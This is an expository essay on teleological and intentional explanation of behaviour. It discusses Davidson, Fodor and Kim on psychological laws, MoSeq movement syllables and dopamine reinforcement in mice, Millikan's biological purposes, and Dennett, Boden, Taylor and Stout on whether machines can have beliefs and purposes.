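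Natural selection can do the same for animals. Jonathan Bennett used it, along with learning, to explain why an animal's various ways of getting food belong in one class, and the idea extends to different species. An animal loses feeding time if it flees too early but may be eaten if it waits too long. It can safely wait longer when shelter is close, whether it escapes by flying or by jetting water. If the ancestors of pigeons and octopuses both faced this choice for long enough, we have some reason to expect the shelter law to hold for both. Animals may also learn when to flee if they survive their early mistakes.

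This gives the psychologist the reason Kim said she lacked for extending her results to an animal with a different brain. But it supports only regularities that selection or learning would favour. It gives no reason to think that an octopus will remember the place of an attack for as long as a pigeon does. Even the shelter law might fail for octopuses if the eels that hunt them can follow them into crevices.

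So "fleeing" may be projectible for the moment of escape but not for the memory of it. Davidson made a similar point about Goodman's colour word "grue". It is useless for predicting the colour of emeralds, but it suits "emerires", which are emeralds if someone examines them before the chosen date and sapphires otherwise. All emerires are grue, because emeralds are green and sapphires are blue. Davidson concluded that words are suited or unsuited *to each other* for stating laws. If he is right, whether pain or fleeing is a projectible kind depends on what we want to predict about it.

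Kim could accept this and still say that each species' behaviour reduces to its own physiology. Block thinks that part of the disagreement is over the word "reduction". Explaining every case of a law reduces it in one sense, but not in another if each type of case needs a different explanation.

### Davidson's standard of rationality

Fodor and Kim were arguing about the variety of physical forms, but Davidson's reason for denying strict psychological laws would hold even if everyone had the same kind of brain. He held that each mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict law connects mental kinds of event with physical kinds.

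Many people thought this combination made no sense. Davidson quotes Charles Taylor's remark that we have no ground for suggesting that mental events are brain processes unless "a given mental event" is always accompanied by a given brain process. Davidson objects that a particular event happens only once, so it can't *always* be accompanied by anything. Taylor must have meant a kind of event. But this morning's alarm in one pigeon can be a particular event in its brain even if other alarms are brain events of different kinds. Taylor went on to allow that there could be identity without such laws.

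Davidson's argument against strict laws starts from measurement. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to show otherwise, we would suspect the measurements, or doubt that the rods were rigid. Without a principle like this, we couldn't assign lengths to things.

Davidson thought that we apply words like "believe" and "want" by a different standard, under which a person's beliefs, desires and actions must fit together reasonably. Suppose a walker sees a bear and stays where he is. He may think it is tame, or want to photograph it, or have read that running is dangerous. We choose the explanation that best fits everything else he says and does, and may revise it as we learn more. A physiologist describing his brain doesn't have to make its states fit together reasonably.

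Attempts to define beliefs by behaviour fail by the same standard. If a man says "yes" when we ask whether there is life on Mars, his answer is evidence that he believes it only if he understands English, noticed the question and meant to answer it. Davidson argued that whenever we add such a condition to repair a behavioural definition, we find that we need another, which is also mental.

Suppose a brain state has so far accompanied a certain belief in everyone we have studied. New evidence about one of these people may lead us to say she never had the belief, because we can make better sense of her without it. If we kept the belief only to preserve the match with her brain, Davidson would say we had changed the subject. Claudi Brink (2012), in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism*, argues that Fodor's argument can't establish this. At most, Fodor shows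 that we can state psychological generalisations precisely only by changing to another vocabulary, whereas Davidson adds that after the change we are no longer explaining beliefs.

The shelter law might still count as one of the rough generalisations that Davidson allowed, but his argument may not apply to pigeons. If the psychologist counts a pigeon as having registered the hawk whenever the hawk has been in plain view for two seconds, she doesn't need to interpret the pigeon as reasonable. Her law could then be fairly strict, though a critic might say that it was no longer about the pigeon's beliefs.

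### Explanation by ends without causes

Scott Sehon, in *Teleological Realism* (2005), goes further than Davidson and denies that explanations by purpose are causal. When we say that Joan went to the kitchen to get a glass of wine, he thinks we are citing the state of affairs her behaviour was directed at, rather than an earlier state that caused it. Frederick Stoutland sets out and criticises this view in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* (2007).

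Such explanations rest on the principles that agents act in ways appropriate to their goals, given their situation and beliefs, and that their goals are of value from their point of view. Sehon holds that neither principle follows from physical science, so he accepts as a brute fact that they work so well for human beings. He doesn't think they apply to a heat-seeking missile or a wasp, whose behaviour we can explain without them. But a cat's behaviour is rich enough for us to understand what it values, such as eating or being let outside.

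Davidson challenged people who deny that reasons are causes to explain the difference between a reason someone merely has and the reason he acts on. Sehon answers by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a pigeon took off from a hawk and landed beside some grain. If it would have flown the other way had the hawk been sitting on the grain, it was escaping. A causal theorist can agree with all this and say that it shows which state of the bird caused it to fly.

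Stoutland agrees with Sehon that we can't reduce everyday explanations of action to physics, but he objects that many of these explanations don't mention a goal. For example, he waves at a friend because the friend waved at him, and he swims in the morning because he enjoys it. He also thinks "cause" has a wider meaning than Sehon allows, so an explanation by reasons can be causal without relying on a universal law. He doesn't find the success of everyday explanations mysterious either, since he sees no need for physics to support them.

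His most useful objection here is that Sehon confuses describing behaviour by its end with explaining it by its end. "He was waving" describes what the man meant by moving his arm, while "because his friend waved" explains his action by an earlier event. Similarly, "the pigeon is fleeing" classifies its movements by their end, while "because a hawk came" explains them by an event.

The shelter law has this structure. An end determines which events count as fleeing, and the law relates those events to two measurable distances. The rest of the law still depends partly on the end, because "shelter" means a place that is good for hiding in.

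### Testing the shelter law

These views would lead the psychologist to treat her law in different ways:

| View | What kind of law it is | What she can test |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism in all animals that flee | Potentially as strict as the physiology behind it | Whether every such animal has the mechanism |
| Fodor | One law for all these animals, with exceptions | Whether it holds for octopuses, and whether physiology explains the exceptions |
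| Kim | A separate law for each species or physical structure | The pigeon law on more pigeons, and an octopus law from the beginning |
| Davidson | A rough generalisation, if it is about what animals believe and want | How often it holds |
| Sehon | Not a physical law | Whether this animal would have acted differently if something else had served its goal |
| Stoutland | At most a rough generalisation, if it is about reasons for acting | What the animal was doing, and separately why |

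Experiments can test part of the disagreement between Fodor and Kim. Suppose the psychologist runs two hundred trials with octopuses and finds that the shelter law holds about as well as it did for pigeons. Kim could say that she has found two local laws that happen to agree. But if she then correctly predicts the same result for lizards and crabs, the agreement becomes hard to treat as an accident. If the law fails in one species after another, she should limit it to pigeons, as Kim would advise. Neither result would refute Davidson, who denies only that such a law could be made strict while still being about what animals believe and want.

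## Sorting animal behaviour by movement, consequence or function

Anyone testing the shelter law on octopuses has to watch one and decide when it starts to flee. Ethologists, the biologists who study what animals do of their own accord, routinely make such decisions. In his textbook *Animal Behaviour* (1966), the British ethologist Robert Hinde distinguished two ways of describing behaviour. A physical description gives the pattern of muscle contractions or, in practice, of postures and limb movements, while a description by consequence gives the behaviour's effect.

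Suppose a mouse takes a sunflower seed from a ledge a little above its head. We can describe its behaviour by form, as rearing (its hind feet stayed where they were, its back straightened and its forepaws left the floor), or by consequence, as getting a seed. The mouse could rear in the same way in an empty corner and get no seed, or it could get one by climbing onto a wooden block instead. These are Hinde's two kinds of description, and they correspond roughly to movement and achievement.

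Behaviour can be described by its consequences without mentioning an end, but ethologists find it hard to stop there. Hinde himself, in 1974, defined aggression as behaviour "directed toward causing physical injury" to another. "Directed toward" describes an end, and so the definition sensibly includes a bite that misses but excludes a clumsy step that crushes a chick.

Many ethologists have tried to record behaviour without referring to its ends. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen defined behaviour in 1955 as the total movements made by the intact animal. According to *On aims and methods of cognitive ethology*, he was hostile to any teleological reasoning in ethology, although he made survival value one of the field's four main problems. He wanted to describe a movement first and ask afterwards what it was good for.

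This order has a practical advantage, because a label that includes a function may be wrong. An ethologist who records "head forward" rather than "head-forward threat" can still find out whether the posture is a threat instead of assuming it. *On growth and form of animal behavior* (2025), which gives a geometrical account of how animals move, lists several displays that biologists have traditionally read as messages. For example, they take an antelope's high leap in front of a predator as a signal that the antelope can outrun it.

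### From video to syllables

For a long time, the weakness of physical description was that somebody had to do the describing. Neurobiologists at Harvard Medical School developed a program called MoSeq, short for Motion Sequencing, that divides a mouse's movements into recurring units without being told what to look for. They call the units "syllables". The first version needed a special camera that measures depth. Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024), in *Keypoint-MoSeq*, adapted it to ordinary video. In outline, the newer version works like this:

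1. A camera films a mouse in an open box, and a neural network marks eight points on its body in every frame: the two ears and six points along the middle of the back.
2. The program shifts and turns each frame so that the mouse is always in the centre and facing the same way. Walking north and walking south now look alike.
3. It compresses the positions of the points into a few numbers that describe the mouse's pose.
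4. It treats the pose as changing, at any moment, by one of several simple rules. In the simplest form of such a rule, next pose = A × present pose + b + noise. A left turn has one set of values for A and b, and the start of a rear has another. Each rule is a syllable.
5. It looks for the rules, and the moments of switching between them, that best fit the whole recording. A setting called "stickiness" controls how readily it switches.

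Nothing in these steps refers to seeds, cats or what the mouse is after.

The hardest part was dealing with tracking errors. Even when a mouse sits still for five seconds, the points the network marks on it jitter, and the original MoSeq wrongly classified the jitter as very brief changes of behaviour. The newer version also estimates how unreliable each point is in each frame. If the point at the base of the tail jumps while the others stay put, the program can treat the jump as an error.

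In Weinreb and colleagues' recordings, the program found 25 syllables that people could easily tell apart. When the researchers gave it artificial data with no underlying blocks of movement, it did not find distinct syllables. They also put motion sensors on the heads of mice, and the readings tended to change abruptly where the program had placed a boundary between syllables.

Three other programs did worse on that test. B-SOiD, for example, switched labels five to ten times during a single rear, while keypoint-MoSeq usually switched once at the start and once at the end. But all four programs captured coarse features of the movement equally well, so keypoint-MoSeq's advantage is in finding where one movement stops and the next begins.

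### A law about syllables

A class of movements is useful to psychologists only if it supports laws. The best evidence that syllables support laws comes from Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*. They used the depth-camera version of MoSeq on 14 mice exploring a bare arena in the dark, and found 37 commonly used syllables with a median length of 400 milliseconds. At the same time, they recorded the release of dopamine, a chemical signal between nerve cells, in the dorsolateral striatum, the region that the rats in the devaluation experiments needed for their habits.

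Nearly every syllable came with a small burst of dopamine, and the size of the burst varied from one occurrence to the next. After a syllable coincided with a larger burst, the mouse used it more over the next several minutes, and after a smaller burst, less. The size of the burst had little connection with the later use of the syllables just before and after it.

These correlations might exist because something else caused both the dopamine and the repetition. So Markowitz and colleagues built a system that recognised a chosen syllable while the mouse was performing it and used a pulse of light to trigger a dopamine release, matched in strength to the natural bursts. Each mouse went through the procedure with six syllables in turn. Mice that received dopamine came to use the chosen syllable more than control mice did, and continued to in later sessions without the light. Their use of the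 other syllables did not change.

The dopamine did not change how the mouse moved at the time. But when the experimenters triggered it only for the fastest quarter of a syllable's occurrences, the mouse later performed that syllable faster. When they chose the slowest quarter, the mouse later performed it more slowly.

This is close to a law of effect for movements, and it avoids most criticisms of the older laws. The program identifies a syllable without reference to dopamine, and the experimenters choose the target before they see whether it becomes more frequent. Six syllables allow six tests that the law could fail, much as Meehl's Martian tried his seeds on several responses.

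Only some of the mice learned, but the failures followed a pattern. Mice whose behaviour depended more on their natural bursts learned better from the artificial ones, and syllables that usually came with large bursts were easier to reinforce.

Markowitz and colleagues say that mice build their sequences of movement as if to maximise dopamine, which sounds like an end. They support this with a computer model that learns which syllable to perform next from the dopamine that followed earlier choices. The model reproduces much of the order in which real mice use syllables. We don't need a teleological law to explain its success, because the model relies only on past events, as Skinner's explanations did.

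The experiment also only partly separates movement from achievement. In an empty arena, a particular type of rearing movement always lifts the nose to about the same height. A mouse that rears more often may have learned to make that movement or to raise its nose to that height. To find out which, the experimenters would have to make the same movement produce a different result, for instance by tilting the floor.

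### What the experimenter chooses

The user of MoSeq still makes several decisions, the most important of which is the time scale. Weinreb and colleagues explain that users set the stickiness to capture the changes that mice make several times in a few seconds. With other settings, the same program detected much faster movements that go with sniffing. In *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, a study of mice bred as models of Alzheimer's disease, the experimenters set the stickiness so that the syllables would be about as long as the units another program had produced.

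The user also decides which parts of the body the program analyses. The Alzheimer's experimenters left out the middle and tip of the tail. None of Weinreb and colleagues' eight points is on a paw. If a mouse pressed a lever with its left paw and then with its right, moving its back the same way each time, the program would probably classify both presses as the same syllable, whereas Watson would have counted two different responses.

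The program infers the number of syllables from the data, as *A paradigm shift in translational psychiatry through rodent neuroethology* explains, so users don't set it in advance. But asking for shorter syllables is likely to produce different ones, and someone has to decide which are common enough to report. Even with identical settings, the program divides the same recording slightly differently each time it starts from a new random number. Weinreb and colleagues recommend comparing many runs and choosing one that resembles the consensus.

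So these classes depend on human choices, but choosing a time scale of 400 milliseconds or a point on a mouse's back doesn't make the classes depend on ends. Users can also defend a time scale by showing that it gives orderly results, which was Skinner's rule for response classes. Weinreb and colleagues similarly showed that dopamine changed more sharply at the boundaries of their syllables than at the boundaries drawn by the rival programs.

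Ends are more likely to enter the classification when people name the syllables. An observer has to watch the clips, and may label two of them "grooming" because both clean the fur. But the dopamine law doesn't depend on the name, and would hold just as well if the syllable were called "syllable 14".

### When the usual movement stops working

A harder test for syllables is to change what a movement achieves. Suppose (with invented figures) that a mouse often takes seeds from the ledge, and a wooden block has always stood beside the ledge. After one syllable, a slow walk with the head up, the mouse rears 60 times in 100, turns away 24 times, grooms 12 times and climbs onto the block 4 times. It has never taken a seed from the block, because it has never needed to.

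The experimenter now raises the ledge so that the mouse can reach it only from the block. The syllable table still predicts 60 rears and 4 climbs. A teleological law predicts that the mouse will mostly climb, once it has registered that climbing brings the seed within reach.

A defender of syllables can answer that the first seed the mouse gets from the block will probably cause a burst of dopamine, after which the mouse will climb more often. This could explain the second climb and later ones, but not why a mouse would inspect the new arrangement and go straight to the block. Skinner's law had similar trouble with the rat that immediately switched to its other paw. If the mouse solved the problem by pushing the block somewhere else, its movement might be a syllable that isn't in the table.

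Markowitz and colleagues didn't set out to test this, and a mouse has few problems to solve in a bare arena. *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* (2026) comes a little closer to a test, because the injury takes away some of an animal's usual movements. The researchers used keypoint-MoSeq to compare mice before and after the injury. Three syllables in which the mouse accelerated forward became rarer within a day, as did two of the three turning syllables they examined. One grooming syllable became rarer only in the later tests, a week or more after the injury.

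That is valuable for measuring damage and recovery. But we can't tell from the number of forward syllables whether an injured mouse has stopped trying to reach a corner or now drags itself there. We would need to record where it ends up, then block its new route to see whether it finds another. A syllable's label also stays the same if the mouse has lost its taste for the seed, so the label can't replace a devaluation test.

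Researchers can combine the two kinds of description by recording syllables together with their results. Many laboratories could do this easily, since the camera already shows where the mouse is. The lecture notes *What is behavior and what does it mean for psychologists?* recommend distinguishing an animal's spatial relation to things from both the structure and the consequences of its behaviour. MoSeq's second step removes this relation by turning the image of every mouse to face the same way, so a mouse running from a cat and a mouse running towards food may be performing the same syllable.

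### Millikan's mouse

Ruth Millikan argues that picking out behaviour requires some idea of what it is for. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* she describes a mouse called Amos running away from a cat on her kitchen floor. Amos is also running towards a broom, between a black square and a tomato stain, towards London, and thirteen times as fast as the second hand of the clock. All these descriptions are true, and we could add endlessly many more, but only a few are useful to a scientist who studies behaviour.

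Millikan argues that we can't pick out the useful descriptions of what an animal does by looking for patterns that recur. A heartbeat recurs with great regularity, and every blink briefly disentangles a mouse's eyelashes from its eyebrows, yet she counts neither as behaviour under that description. She thinks looking for laws works no better. The knee-jerk reflex obeys a very reliable law, but she doesn't count it as behaviour because, as far as anyone knows, it does nothing for us.

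Her own criterion is biological purpose, meaning the useful effect that a behaviour had often enough in the history of the species to help explain why its members now have the mechanisms that produce it. Amos is running away from the cat, rather than towards London, because his ancestors' running sometimes took them away from predators and so helped their kind to spread, which running towards London never did. This is the historical version of Wright's formula that Millikan had recommended.

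An animal's behaviour can have a purpose the animal doesn't know about, and evolution need not have shaped each purpose separately. If someone trains you to blink by smiling whenever you do it, your blink acquires the purpose of producing smiles, even if you never notice the connection. It acquires this purpose because your ability to learn evolved to work this way.

MoSeq gives some reason to doubt Millikan's claim that every study of behaviour relies on guesses about biological purpose. Weinreb and colleagues didn't tell the program what rearing is for, and they left parts of the body untracked without claiming that those parts have no function. The resulting classes still supported a law about dopamine. Millikan could reply that the researchers had already guessed that movements of the trunk matter and heartbeats don't. That is probably true, but function plays a much smaller role in that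 guess than it would in deciding which movements belong together.

Her case is stronger for the behaviour that the program can't separate. "Mice run away from cats" is a useful generalisation, and no list of syllables expresses it. The zoologist J. Z. Young made a similar complaint in the London Review of Books about a reference book entry that defined behaviour as movement produced by muscle. He thought behaviour was doing something that affects survival, such as hunting or escaping, and called these "the uses of movement".

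### Functions that nobody can see

The obvious objection to Millikan is that her definition of function depends, as she says herself, on natural selection that happened long ago rather than on an animal's present properties or dispositions. Two animals could therefore move in the same way, in the same surroundings, and be doing different things because their ancestors were selected for different effects, and filming them would not reveal the difference.

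Sciences sometimes classify things by their history. Geologists call a rock igneous if it formed from molten material. They don't need to have seen it form, because its crystals are good evidence of its origin. Biologists can similarly look for evidence of a behaviour's function by comparing related species, or by testing whether an effect of the behaviour still helps animals survive.

Researchers usually have to describe a behaviour before they can study its function. Millikan mentions Colin Beer's long struggle to find out which parts of laughing gulls' calls and displays were the real units of behaviour. An observer who doesn't yet know the function can record the form and consequences and revise the classes later. Function then works better as a hypothesis about a class than as the rule for deciding which behaviours belong to it.

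Millikan's criterion also does not serve the purpose Charles Taylor wanted ends to serve. A behaviour can have a biological purpose and still be one fixed response to one stimulus, as the squid's escape is. Whether an animal will use other means to the same end depends on its present abilities, and experiments can test this without any knowledge of its ancestors.

Millikan also argues that psychologists who accept explanations from natural selection can't describe an animal's psychology only by what is inside the animal, because those explanations refer to the environment. Buller, in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, replies that this misinterprets why the explanations mention the environment. He thinks they are fully compatible with describing an animal's psychology that way.

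### What biologists count as behaviour

Scientists have no agreed definition of behaviour that could help us choose between these views. Uher notes in *What is behaviour* that many standard works, including Hinde's textbook, never define behaviour. In *Behavioural biologists don't agree on what constitutes behaviour*, Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) found more than 25 different published definitions, then surveyed members of three scientific societies. The 174 people in their final sample judged twenty possible examples of behaviour and thirteen general statements about it.

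No item on either list won unanimous approval. Geese flying in a V came closest, at 99.1 per cent, while a beetle swept away by a current got 4.6 per cent, counting each "unsure" as half an approval. Fifty-two per cent of respondents contradicted themselves at least once, and professionals did so about as often as everyone else. Of the 24 who agreed that behaviour always involves muscles, 18 also said that a sponge pumping water is behaving, although sponges have no muscles.

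The answers count against the view that behaviour is simply movement. Only 7.6 per cent approved the statement that behaviour always involves movement, and 81 per cent counted a person's decision to do nothing tomorrow if it rains as behaviour. Levitis and his colleagues include inaction in their own definition, such as when a guard dog recognises its owner and holds back from barking. On film, that dog would look much the same as one that hadn't noticed anybody.

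Millikan's criterion fits the survey only partly. The respondents clearly rejected seven examples as behaviour. Four of these serve no function: a beetle being swept along by a current, a horse becoming arthritic, a mouse floating in space and a frog orbiting the Sun with the rest of the Earth. The other three, a rabbit growing thicker fur for the winter, a person sweating in the heat and a cat producing insulin, have obvious survival value. Biological purpose may therefore explain why being swept away isn't behaviour, but it can't explain why sweating isn't.

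Levitis and his colleagues don't count sweating in the heat as behaviour, because they think processes in cells, tissues and organs can explain it. They define behaviour as a coordinated response of the whole organism, so a person who moves into the shade because of the heat is behaving.

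## Intentional descriptions and whether a machine can satisfy them

A guard dog that has recognised its owner and one that has noticed nobody may look exactly alike on film. They differ in how things are for the dog, and to state that difference we need an intentional description, which gives things as an agent takes them to be. ("Intentional" is a technical term here. A fear can be intentional in this sense although nobody is afraid on purpose.)

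Suppose Anna sees a harmless grass snake on a garden path, mistakes it for an adder and runs. Under Charles Taylor's original law, an animal does what its situation requires for some end, but Anna's safety doesn't require her to run. To explain why she runs, we have to mention a venomous snake, although there isn't one. Bennett's repaired law allows for this, provided an animal can register something false.

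A true intentional description can also become false when we replace one name for a thing with another. The snake on the path is the pet that Anna's neighbour lost last week, and she would love to find it. If the snake on the path is two metres away, then so is the neighbour's pet, because distance doesn't depend on what we call things. But although Anna believes that the snake on the path is dangerous, she doesn't believe that the neighbour's pet is dangerous. This matters for predicting what she will do, because if someone told her that the snake was the neighbour's pet, she would go back with a box to catch it.

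Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used this kind of replacement as a test. He counted an expression as intentional if replacing one name for a thing with another can make a true statement false, or if we can't infer that the thing it mentions exists. For example, "the alchemist looked for the philosopher's stone" doesn't imply that the stone exists. Dennett granted that this looked slapdash, but he thought people could agree about particular cases without agreeing on a formal definition.

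Bennett later complained that the test doesn't help ethologists or psychologists, and that some expressions meet it without being intentional. For example, arithmetic guarantees that eight is more than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but arithmetic doesn't guarantee that there are more than seven planets.

Taylor gave intentionality its own chapter in *The Explanation of Behaviour* because he held that we can't describe action without it. When we describe behaviour as an action, we describe it by the agent's end, and an agent has an end only under some description. If a man pumps water into a cistern without knowing that the water is poisoned, the action, for him, is filling the cistern. Someone who did know could make the same movements with the same results and be committing murder. So a psychologist who classifies behaviour by action classifies it partly by how agents see what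 they are doing.

### Whether a physical system can have beliefs

The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena are about something and that no physical phenomena are. Many later philosophers concluded that nothing purely physical could have beliefs. Here is the argument, applied to Anna:

1. Anna's belief can be false, and whether we report it correctly depends on how she identifies the snake.
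2. Purely physical descriptions of her brain don't have these features. If a nerve cell is firing, it is firing whatever we call it.
3. So no physical description means the same as "Anna believes that the snake is venomous".
4. So nothing purely physical believes anything.

The British philosopher Margaret Boden accepted the third step and rejected the fourth in *Intentionality and Physical Systems* (1970). She held that people are purely physical systems under another description. The physical and intentional descriptions are logically distinct, and we can't translate one into the other, but both can be true of the same thing.

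Chess illustrates her point. "The white king is in checkmate" doesn't mean the same as any description of carved wood, since people can play chess with bottle tops or on a screen. But a piece of wood can still be in checkmate. The comparison is limited because the piece is in checkmate only by the rules people play by, whereas Anna's belief doesn't seem to depend on anybody else's rules.

Boden thought her opponents were claiming more than that psychological terms cannot be translated into physiological ones. They held that where a psychological explanation is appropriate, no physiological or other causal account could also be adequate, which is close to Malcolm's view of the man on the ladder. She replied that the features of intentionality depend entirely on physical processes, so a causal account can explain them, at least in physical systems of a specific sort.

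*Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (Boden, 1972) gives a better idea of what sort of system this is. Colby's enthusiastic *Book Review* (1973) explains that Boden took computer models as the key analogy. A system's model of a goal can direct its behaviour because the model, unlike the goal, already exists.

A hospital robot might steer by a stored map that lists one charger twice, as "the charger by the lift" and as "charger 4". When a nurse reports that charger 4 is broken, the robot crosses off that entry and heads for the charger by the lift. An engineer can explain every step electronically, and can point to the duplicate entries to explain why one name cannot replace the other in a description of what the robot is seeking. If the map also lists a charger that nobody installed, the robot may search for it.

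The cybernetic definition of purpose couldn't cover a robot's search for a charger that doesn't exist, because no signals from the charger could correct the robot's course. Boden held that mechanistic and purposive explanations complement each other, and that we lose explanatory power if we keep only the mechanistic ones. She suggested that programmers should simulate the psychology of William McDougall, who rejected mechanism and made purpose fundamental to behaviour. Colby had reservations because he thought McDougall's theory was too holistic to model in parts.

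The robot's map also raises a difficulty for Boden. We call one pattern of voltages "charger 4" because an engineer set it up that way. If the pattern were about the charger only because the engineer interprets it as such, the robot's intentionality would be borrowed, like the checkmate.

### Dennett's chess computer

Daniel Dennett worked on this difficulty as a student at Oxford in the 1960s. In his foreword to *Content and Consciousness Revisited*, edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard (2015), he recalls wanting to get rid of the imagined clerk inside the head who sorts ideas by their content. He thought that networks of nerve cells could learn by something like evolution, so no clerk would have to read the signals. This led him towards a "centralist" theory of intentionality, a largely unexamined alternative that he says Taylor's book had suggested.

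In his 1965 thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*, Dennett also cites Taylor when he observes that even behaviourists' phrases such as "x grabbed the lever" interpret behaviour or refer to its purpose, whereas strict statements about motion do not. He remarks that a machine could do anything a mind or brain can do, "for what that is worth".

By 1971 he was approaching the question from the side of prediction. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to know its next move. You could predict it in three ways:

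- From the physical stance, you work out from the laws of nature what the machine's circuits will do. This would be hopelessly laborious for a chess game, but it is the right stance for predicting that a flooded computer won't work.
- From the design stance, you assume that each part will do its job, and follow the program through. You needn't know what the parts consist of, but you must know what they are for.
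- From the intentional stance, you ask what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has. If you leave a rook undefended, you expect the machine to take it, unless taking it would lose the game.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance could still predict their moves, though not reliably, since a flaw in the program could make any prediction wrong.

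Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He therefore thought it was misplaced to ask whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs, since we can call what it has beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" and predict the same moves. He said the intentional stance works regardless of what the system is made of, where it came from, whether it is conscious and whether it has any moral standing. He granted that a chess computer's rationality is "pinched and artificial", because it does nothing except play chess.

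The stance applies to animals too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know, without having studied mazes, which way it will go. Dennett says we could even use the stance on the inhabitants of a distant planet, provided natural selection had shaped them. We would first work out what they needed and what threatened them, and then what it would be useful for them to know.

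He admits that the ascriptions are circular, since we infer an animal's beliefs from its desires and its desires from its beliefs. He also observes that when a prediction fails, people first revise the information or goals they have ascribed, and only later doubt the system's rationality. If the mouse runs towards the cat, perhaps it hadn't seen the cat. That may be true, but someone who always revised in this way could never be shown to be wrong. To avoid this, as with Meehl's reinforcers, we have to settle what the mouse knows and wants from some of its behaviour and then predict the rest.

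### What behaviour has to be like

Bennett was on Dennett's side but thought he had left out the hard part, a theory of which behaviour warrants talk of beliefs and desires. Without one, Bennett said in his 1983 comments, the intentional stance expresses only a liking for one way of talking, "a kind of dim poetry". He wanted criteria, whereas Dennett had written that some acts "speak eloquently" of intelligence.

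Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, repeats the complaint with the thermostat as an example. Dennett allowed that we can adopt the intentional stance towards a thermostat and say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was too cold and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Much of what he wrote suggests that we need no justification for doing this. Bennett replied that we do need one, and that his unity condition supplies it. Since one simple mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, we gain nothing by attributing thoughts to it.

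He advised Dennett to drop the word "stance" because it made Dennett sound more permissive than he was. Dennett held that there is a fact about whether a thing's behaviour has the right patterns.

They also disagreed about how to decide what an animal believes. Bennett's example is an animal that catches flies and sometimes snaps up a bit of bark that the wind blows past. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark. If we could never justify the first description, we could never say that an animal was mistaken, and an account of belief that doesn't allow for mistakes is useless.

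Dennett thought we had to appeal to evolution to say what an animal is trying to get. On his view, if its snapping survived because it brought in flies, the animal is trying to get flies. Bennett accepts this as one possible ground, but he thinks the animal's other behaviour can supply another. If it also digs for flies, lies in wait for them, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we can say that it mistook the bark it snapped at for a fly.

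We can find out whether an entry in the robot's map is about the charger by seeing whether the robot uses that entry when it plans a route, runs low on power, or has to get past a locked door, so we don't have to ask the engineer what the entry means.

### Whose purposes a machine has

Dennett also illustrated mistakes with a drinks machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake, but after somebody moves the machine to a bar in Panama, accepting a quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett said the difference lies in what its owners want from it.

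Bennett objected that the machine is much too simple to make mistakes, and that it has no goal, since it does nothing to get coins. But the example fits Taylor's later view that a machine has purposes only relative to the people who use it, whereas an agent's purposes are its own. The same computer may be working out wages for one person and keeping a room warm for another, and which of these it is really doing depends on the people using it.

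On this view, an agent differs from a machine partly because its actions originate in it and partly because it has a point of view. In *The concept of a person*, collected in 1985, Taylor says that a person must have his own point of view, and that his choices, plans and sense of himself must in some sense start from him. He also describes a person as someone we can address and who can reply.

De Sousa (1988), in *Seizing the Hedgehog by the Tail*, suggests that Taylor may be the deepest critic of cognitive science, the attempt to study thinking as a kind of information processing. He traces the criticism to what Taylor calls significance. Things matter to people, people can put into words how they matter, and doing so changes how they matter. A man who decides that he feels envy towards a colleague, not indignation as he had supposed, no longer feels quite the same. De Sousa disagrees with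 Taylor, and jokes that Taylor's position implies that Taylor should stop criticising cognitive science and build a robot, though he thinks Taylor can narrowly escape this conclusion.

Taylor's objection is weaker on where a machine's purposes come from than on whether anything has significance for it. People don't choose to want food or company, and many of their other wants come from their upbringing. A machine can also act against its owner's wishes. If a father wants his chess program to lose to his daughter but forgets to change the setting, it will still try to checkmate her. In that sense the goal belongs to the program, even though a programmer put it there. It is much harder to believe that checkmate matters to the program.

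### Stout's teleological machine

Rowland Stout shares Taylor's interest in ends but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, Stout (1991) argues that an agent is a teleological machine, meaning one that characteristically does whatever is the best means to an end in its situation. He rejects the requirement, which he finds in Taylor, that agents generate their own purposes. On his view, something could be an agent even if it had no power to change its highest goal.

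Most philosophers explain actions by beliefs and desires. If Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it, they say the real explanation is that he *thought* he couldn't afford it. Stout reverses this order by starting from behaviour that adapts to the facts and explaining beliefs as the special conditions under which it goes wrong. One Sunday he walked to the bank to cash a cheque and found it shut. He was behaving as would have been right if the bank had been open, and for Stout, believing that the bank is open consists in behaving that way. Likewise, Anna believes that the snake is venomous because she is working as if it were.

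This depends heavily on what counts as adapting to the facts, and Stout sets a high standard for it. A bird incubates its egg by sitting on it, and would go on sitting even if a warm radiator would do the job better. The pancreas releases insulin when the blood contains too much sugar. But if a doctor is about to inject a large dose of glucose, and the only way to stay safe is to release insulin beforehand, the pancreas will release it too late. A diabetic who understood the danger could act in time, and so by this standard is a teleological machine, while the pancreas is not.

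Stout also ruled out the rule-based computer systems of his day. Suppose such a system controls the temperature of a large building, and somebody leaves a window open beside a sensor. If the program has no rule for open windows, it will do the wrong thing even when it is working properly. A programmer can add a rule, but there will always be another situation that the rules don't cover.

People also meet situations they can't cope with, so it is fair to ask whether they do any better than a program. Stout answers that a person's failures come from poor conditions, such as missing information or a brain that isn't working properly, and that the person would act correctly if we corrected those conditions. But he seems to treat a program's limits as part of what it is, while attributing a person's limits to circumstances.

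A chess program that searches ahead makes the difference harder to maintain. If it misses a winning line because it ran out of time, it may find the line if given more time, and with enough time and memory it could in principle play perfectly. Its failures would then also come from poor conditions.

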